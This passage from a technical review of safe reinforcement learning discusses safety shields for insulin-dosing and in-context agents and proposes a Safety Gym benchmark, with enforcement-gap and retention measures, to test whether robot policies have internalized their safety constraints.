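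Time in range also doesn't capture some problems. In type 2 patients without a pump, the shield made glucose more variable under PPO-Lagrangian, RCPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, even though it increased the patients' time in range. A simpler shield with fixed rules often did worse than no shield. It corrected high glucose with so much insulin that glucose fell too low, then recommended food, which raised glucose again.

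The predictive shield succeeded without changing the policies' weights. It supplied forecasts for the particular patient, which suggests that missing knowledge of the patient caused much of the original harm. But a shield also blocks unsafe actions from a policy that has learned the wrong constraint, so its success can't rule out that these policies had done so.

### Hazards that move from the centre to the edge

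Researchers studying in-context reinforcement learning move the hazards and measure return separately from cost. An in-context agent's weights stay frozen, but it adjusts its behaviour by reading a growing record of its earlier episodes. In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025) include costs in that record so the agent can learn where the hazards are.

In the grid environment SafeDarkRoom, the agent observes its own position but not the goal or the obstacles. One example is a nine-by-nine grid with 25 obstacles, where each step onto an obstacle incurs a cost of 1. In SafeDarkMujoco, the Point and Car robots face a similar task without lidar. The agents find hazards by running into them and should avoid those places in later episodes.

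This setup avoids the problem of ready-made categories, because the agent learns about danger from costs instead of labelled sensors. In principle, it could learn about a new kind of hazard in the same way, but the published tests on these tasks change only the positions of the obstacles and goals.

Many earlier tests of in-context agents moved the goal to a position that training had left out. Moeini and colleagues argue that an agent can often handle this by interpolating between nearby positions it has trained on. They therefore made obstacles and goals more likely near the centre in training and more likely near the edge in testing. If d is a cell's distance from the centre, the relative probabilities are:

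- training: e^(−αd)
- testing: e^(αd)

The constant α controls how strong the shift is. A later paper on the same benchmark illustrates it with α = 0.5. At that value, a corner cell on a nine-by-nine grid has about a tenth of the weight of a cell next to the centre in training, and about ten times its weight in testing. Hazards near the edge are therefore much rarer in training, but they still occur. Moeini and colleagues prove that the two distributions separate completely only as α grows without limit.

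Their training method, SCARED, gives the policy a cost budget as an input and penalizes only the amount by which an episode exceeds it. The multiplier on this penalty follows the worst episode:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (highest expected episodic cost − budget))

Here η is the step size. A costly first episode therefore can't be offset by cheap later ones.

SCARED's agents performed well on the edge-weighted layouts. Their returns rose and their costs fell as the record grew, and nearly all episodes stayed within the budget. But the main results don't compare these costs with costs on centre-weighted layouts, so they don't show how much safety the agents lost when the layouts changed.

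Moeini and colleagues also tested Safe AD, a method that trains an agent to imitate the learning histories of other safe agents. Its results make the two kinds of failure easier to tell apart. On the Point and Car tasks, the agent's return improved from episode to episode but its cost did not fall. It got better at reaching goals without getting safer, which is the pattern to expect from a lost constraint. On a task that limits a four-legged ant's speed, the agent's return fell and its cost rose, which looks more like a general loss of skill.

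Even the first pattern has another explanation. The agent can't sense hazards, so it may have failed to work out where they were from the costs in its record. Such a failure to learn wouldn't show that the agent had learned the wrong rule.

The shift also moves the goals to the edge along with the hazards, so the agent has to travel further, through the most crowded part of the floor. Its cost could rise for that reason alone. Moving only the hazards and leaving the goals near the centre would break the correlation between hazards and the centre more cleanly.

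### Adding a check on the remaining budget

A frozen in-context policy can still choose an action that is likely to exceed its budget. In *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) added a shield to SCARED to make this less likely. The shield predicts each candidate action's future cost and compares it with the remaining budget. In the basic version, an action whose predicted cost exceeds the budget by 2 keeps e^(−2), or about 14 per cent, of its original weight. They tested a more lenient version, which first multiplies the remaining budget by 1.25 or 1.5.

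The shield's test covered 100 tasks in each environment. The half-cheetah and ant tasks use new target speeds from the same range as in training, so the hazards are in new positions only in the first three environments.

| Environment | Return, SCARED | Return, with shield | Cost, SCARED | Cost, with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom | 0.62 | 0.90 | 1.66 | 0.87 |
| Point, from episode 3 | not stated | not stated | 4.00 | 2.99 |
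| Car, from episode 2 | not stated | not stated | 2.95 | 2.37 |
| Half-cheetah | 252.75 | 154.26 | 1.84 | 0.35 |
| Ant | 247.80 | 324.36 | 1.34 | 0.34 |

In SafeDarkRoom, the shield raised return by nearly half and cut cost by about as much. With the shield, the half-cheetah became safer but much worse at its task. Kwon and colleagues suggest that poor predictions made the shield too cautious there.

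The Point and Car averages leave out the earliest episodes, in which the shielded agents had higher costs than the unshielded ones. Kwon and colleagues' stated objective also permits high early costs, because it averages cost over all the test episodes and low-cost later episodes can offset a high-cost first one. An engineer whose robot must be safe from the start would prefer the stricter objective in the SCARED paper.

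Early costs are hard to interpret because an agent that can't sense hazards has to hit one before it can know where it is, however well it has learned to avoid known dangers. Later episodes show whether the agent uses that experience, but by then it has received cost signals from the new environment, which an ordinary frozen policy never does. If those signals stopped, a frozen in-context agent would have no way to locate new hazards, so its safety under the shift depends on continuing to receive them, even though its weights no longer change.

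## How could a benchmark test whether a constraint was internalized?

A researcher could build such a test from the Goal task in Safety Gym or Safety-Gymnasium by changing one thing at a time after training: switching off a safety filter, no longer penalizing the agent for hitting vases, or moving the hazards. The test described below is a proposal, and none of the suites above includes it. In the worked examples, any cost without a named source is illustrative.

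### The same policy with and without a filter

Safety Gym does not include a safety filter, so the researcher has to write one. The source file that builds the environments, *engine.py*, gives other code access to the exact positions of the robot and the hazards. A filter can therefore calculate the distance to each hazard without using the robot's sensors, and it still works after the hazards move.

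The researcher would train some agents with the filter alone, some with the filter and a penalty for unsafe proposals, and some with a Lagrangian penalty and no filter. They would then freeze the weights and run each policy through the same 100 layouts twice, with the filter on and with it off. Safety Gym makes this pairing easy because two runs that begin with the same random seed get the same series of starting layouts. Each reset adds 1 to the seed and draws a layout from the new seed.

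During the unfiltered runs, the filter should keep checking each action without changing it. The log would then show how often the filter would have stepped in, including when the robot narrowly missed a hazard and incurred no cost.

Hamilton and colleagues also made this comparison at intervals during training, freezing the network each time. Doing the same here would show when an agent starts to depend on its filter.

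### When hitting a vase becomes free

Moving between levels 1 and 2 of the Goal task, as Ray and colleagues recommended, changes the cost assigned to a familiar object, the vase. Safety-Gymnasium's *Task Example* shows the code for both levels, and its *Goal* page lists what the robot observes.

| | Goal, level 1 | Goal, level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | 8 | 10 |
| Vases | 1, free to hit | 10, with a cost |
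| Area where objects can appear | 3 by 3 | 4 by 4 |
| Hazards per unit of area | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Lidar readings | 16 for the goal, 16 for hazards, 16 for vases | The same |

The observations have the same format at both levels, so a policy trained at one level can run at the other without modification. No input indicates whether vases have a cost, but the readings differ because ten vases show up in more directions than a single vase does. An agent trained at both levels could therefore learn to avoid vases only where there are many of them, which would be the kind of conditional compliance that the absent-supervisor task measures.

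Levels 1 and 2 differ in too many ways for a clean test. Hazards are about 30 per cent less dense at level 2, so a policy trained at level 1 might spend less time in them without being any more careful. It would probably hit more vases, but that wouldn't break any rule it had learned.

A better comparison uses two copies of level 2 that differ only in whether contact with vases is penalized. Safety Gym has separate settings for observing vases and for penalizing contact with them, and the code that places objects doesn't use the penalty setting, so two copies with the same seed start with identical layouts. In Safety-Gymnasium, making the second copy takes little more than changing one line, while Ji and colleagues say a whole custom environment takes about 100 lines.

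The informative direction is from costly vases to free ones:

1. Train one group of agents with costs for both hazards and vases.
2. Train a baseline group with a cost for hazards only.
3. Let the first group keep learning, but leave the vase cost out of training.
4. Record how often each group hits vases.

The researcher should make the step 3 change in the training code. Safety Gym reports a separate cost only for objects that have a constraint, so turning off the vase constraint in the environment would also turn off the measurement. If the constraint stays on and the training code ignores it, the vase cost becomes a hidden score like the one in AI Safety Gridworlds.

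Keeping the hazard cost in training helps show why agents might start hitting vases. If they still avoid hazards, the missing vase cost is the likely reason. If both costs rise, the agents may be forgetting safe behaviour in general. A group that continues training with both costs would help confirm this.

Vases suit this test because they are small and very light, so an agent that drives through one should lose little time. The Push task offers a similar change, since Safety-Gymnasium's *Push* page lists one pillar at level 1 and four at level 2, and only the level 2 pillars incur a cost. But pillars are rigid, so a robot has a reason to go around them even when hitting them incurs no cost.

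The researcher should count vase contacts as well as their cost. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *FreeGeom* page, level 2 adds cost both for touching a vase and for moving it, so one hard knock could add more cost than several light touches.

An agent may be slow to return to hitting vases because its caution persists or because it rarely explores. In the earlier example with two actions, the agent that seldom tried the shortcut needed about eight times as long as the other to reach 50 per cent, but it took less than twice as many shortcuts along the way. Plotting vase contacts against the number of vases already hit, as well as against training steps, would therefore help to separate the two explanations.

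### Moving the hazards

The remaining condition places hazards where none appeared during training, to detect a robot that has learned to stay near the walls instead of avoiding hazards. The standard Goal task can't produce such a robot, because it has no walls and its sensors don't give the robot's position on the floor. But Safety Gym's builder includes wall blocks and a lidar that detects them, and twenty blocks would enclose a 4-by-4 floor.

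During training, eight hazards appear at random inside a central square 2.83 units wide, which covers half the floor. In the test, they appear only in the surrounding strip, which covers the other half, so their density within the available area stays the same. The weights stay frozen and the robot's sensors and motors are unchanged, so it should still have the skill to avoid hazards.

The builder accepts a list of rectangles for each type of object and picks one with probability proportional to its area. Listing a rectangle more than once makes it more likely to be picked, so the researcher could also test mixtures of central and outer hazards. A policy that fails only when every hazard has moved has learned something more general than one that fails when a quarter have.

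Safety Gym has a separate placement setting for goals, which avoids a problem with SafeDarkRoom, where the goals move outwards with the hazards. The hazards still affect where goals can go, because Safety Gym rejects goal positions that are too close to a hazard. Moving the hazards outwards leaves more room for goals in the centre. Testing an unconstrained agent on the same layouts would show how much this changes the difficulty of the task.

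### Two measures

The enforcement gap measures how much a frozen policy relies on its filter:

enforcement gap = episodic cost with the filter off − episodic cost with the filter on

If turning off the filter raises one policy's cost from 2 to 8 and another's from 2 to 60, their gaps are 6 and 58. The researcher should also report the costs with and without the filter, because a policy with a cost of 60 in both cases has a gap of zero, which would suggest that the filter is useless rather than that the policy is safe.

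Retention measures how much of the benefit of constrained training remains under changed conditions:

retention = 1 − (constrained agent's cost ÷ unconstrained agent's cost)

Both costs are measured in the same condition, with any filter off. A retention of 1 means the constrained agent incurs no cost. A retention of 0 means it is only as safe as an agent that never trained with the constraint, and a negative value means it is less safe. For the vase test, the calculation uses only vase costs, and the baseline is the group that never trained with a vase cost.

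Here is an illustrative example with invented costs:

| Hazard placement | Constrained agent | Unconstrained agent | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 20 | 60 | 0.67 |
| Moved | 64 | 80 | 0.20 |

Before the change, the constrained agent avoids two-thirds of the cost that the unconstrained agent incurs, but afterwards it avoids only a fifth. The rise in the constrained agent's cost from 20 to 64 would not show this decline by itself, because the new layouts might be harder. If the unconstrained agent's cost had risen to 192, a cost of 64 would still mean a retention of 0.67.

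Retention before the change depends on the cost limit. In Safety-Gymnasium's published results for Point on Goal at level 1, PPO had a cost of 48.20. An agent that exactly met the limit of 25 would have a retention of only 0.48 before the change, however well its behaviour held up afterwards. The results should therefore include retention both before and after the change.

The measure is also unreliable when the unconstrained agent is nearly safe. If that agent's cost is 2 and the constrained agent's is 1, retention is 0.5, but the difference is a single step. The two level 1 tasks in CRAX where PPO met the limit would therefore be poor choices for this test.

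### Controls

A benchmark needs to report return alongside every cost, because a parked robot gets the best possible retention (1) and enforcement gap (0). Dividing cost by the number of goals reached would also help, because a robot that covers less ground meets fewer hazards.

The unconstrained baseline should use the same algorithm without the constraint, so PPO-Lagrangian would be compared with PPO and TRPO-Lagrangian with TRPO. Both agents need the same amount of training, the same starting conditions and equally careful tuning. When Hamilton and colleagues tried to replicate earlier studies of safe reinforcement learning, they found that some had given only the safe agents easier starting conditions or better tuning. After they corrected for such differences, almost all of the improvements those studies credited to the safe methods disappeared. A weak baseline would inflate retention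 in the same way.

The number of training runs matters especially because retention combines the uncertainty of two costs. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues found an average margin of ±22 per cent with five seeds. If both costs in the bottom row of the example had that margin, and their errors were independent, retention could range from about −0.05 to 0.45, so five seeds would be too few to distinguish a retention of 0.2 from none. With ten seeds, the range would narrow to roughly 0.06 to 0.34.

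### Looking inside the policy

Two policies with the same scores may avoid hazards for different reasons. Safety Gym gives hazards their own lidar readings, so a researcher can test for this by replacing the 16 hazard readings with readings recorded in another layout and leaving every other input alone. If the policy uses its hazard sensor to stay safe, it should now swerve to avoid hazards that aren't there and drive into real ones. If it only follows the walls, its behaviour should hardly change.

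Setting the hazard readings to zero would be simpler, but the results would be harder to interpret. A zero means that there is no hazard in that direction, and a robot trained among eight hazards would rarely have received zeros in every direction. Swapped readings may also conflict with the vase and goal readings in ways that never occurred in training. A change in behaviour is therefore stronger evidence when it is specific, such as a detour around a hazard that isn't there.

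Researchers can also look for information about hazards in the network's internal activity, often with a probe, which is a small model trained to predict something from that activity. A successful probe would be weak evidence that the constraint was internalized, because the network receives hazard readings as input. A policy that ignores the constraint could still carry information about where the hazards are. Researchers would also have to alter that internal information and show that the robot's route changes.

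Some researchers design the policy to be easier to interpret from the start. In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Normalizing Flow Policies*, Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2024) pass each proposed action through a series of mathematical transformations. Each transformation adjusts the action to satisfy one constraint, so a reader can see which step enforces which constraint. They report that their agents satisfied the constraints throughout learning.

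The method covers constraints that apply at every moment, not a budget for a whole episode. It also relies on transformations that the designers derive from their knowledge of the task. Because the designers built the constraint into the policy, inspecting the policy doesn't reveal what an ordinary network learns from a cost penalty.

Removing a component can show where an agent's knowledge of danger lies. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (2020) describes an agent that follows constraints written in ordinary language, using a learned module that helps it recognize what the constraints restrict. Removing that module increased violations beyond the permitted level by 66.67 per cent, but the full agent's excess was close to zero, so the absolute increase may have been very small. The test also requires a separate module to remove, which a standard Safety Gym policy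 doesn't have.

### Objections to the test

No test can cover every change a robot might meet. A policy could pass with hazards at the edge of the floor and fail when they start to move. A pass is therefore evidence only about the changes tested, and the results should list retention for each one. A failure can be more conclusive. If a robot can detect the hazards and still reaches its goals, but drives through hazards because they have moved, it hasn't internalized the constraint in the sense used here.

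If the test were published, developers could train on the new placements, and a pass would then show only that the agent had practised on them. To prevent this, the benchmark's maintainers could keep some placements private and replace them from time to time. Safety-Gymnasium lets users change the number and position of objects, so new versions would be easy to make.

Behaviour can't reveal what a policy represents, and swapping the sensor readings only partly addresses this limitation. But the working definition of an internalized constraint concerns behaviour. If two policies stay equally safe under every change that matters to the designer, differences in their internal workings have no practical effect on safety. The test should include any situation the designer can name in which the two policies would behave differently.

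For a robot whose filter will always be on, the question may not matter, provided that the filter works. The enforcement gap is still useful to the engineer who has to decide how reliable the filter must be. Suppose that the filter fails in a fraction q of episodes, and that failures are no more likely in dangerous layouts than in safe ones. The average cost is then:

cost with the filter on + q × enforcement gap

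If the filter failed in one episode out of a hundred, the policy with a gap of 58 would average 2.58 unsafe steps per episode, and the policy with a gap of 6 would average 2.06. Where a single collision is unacceptable, that small difference matters less than the average of 60 unsafe steps the first policy would take in each episode when its filter failed.
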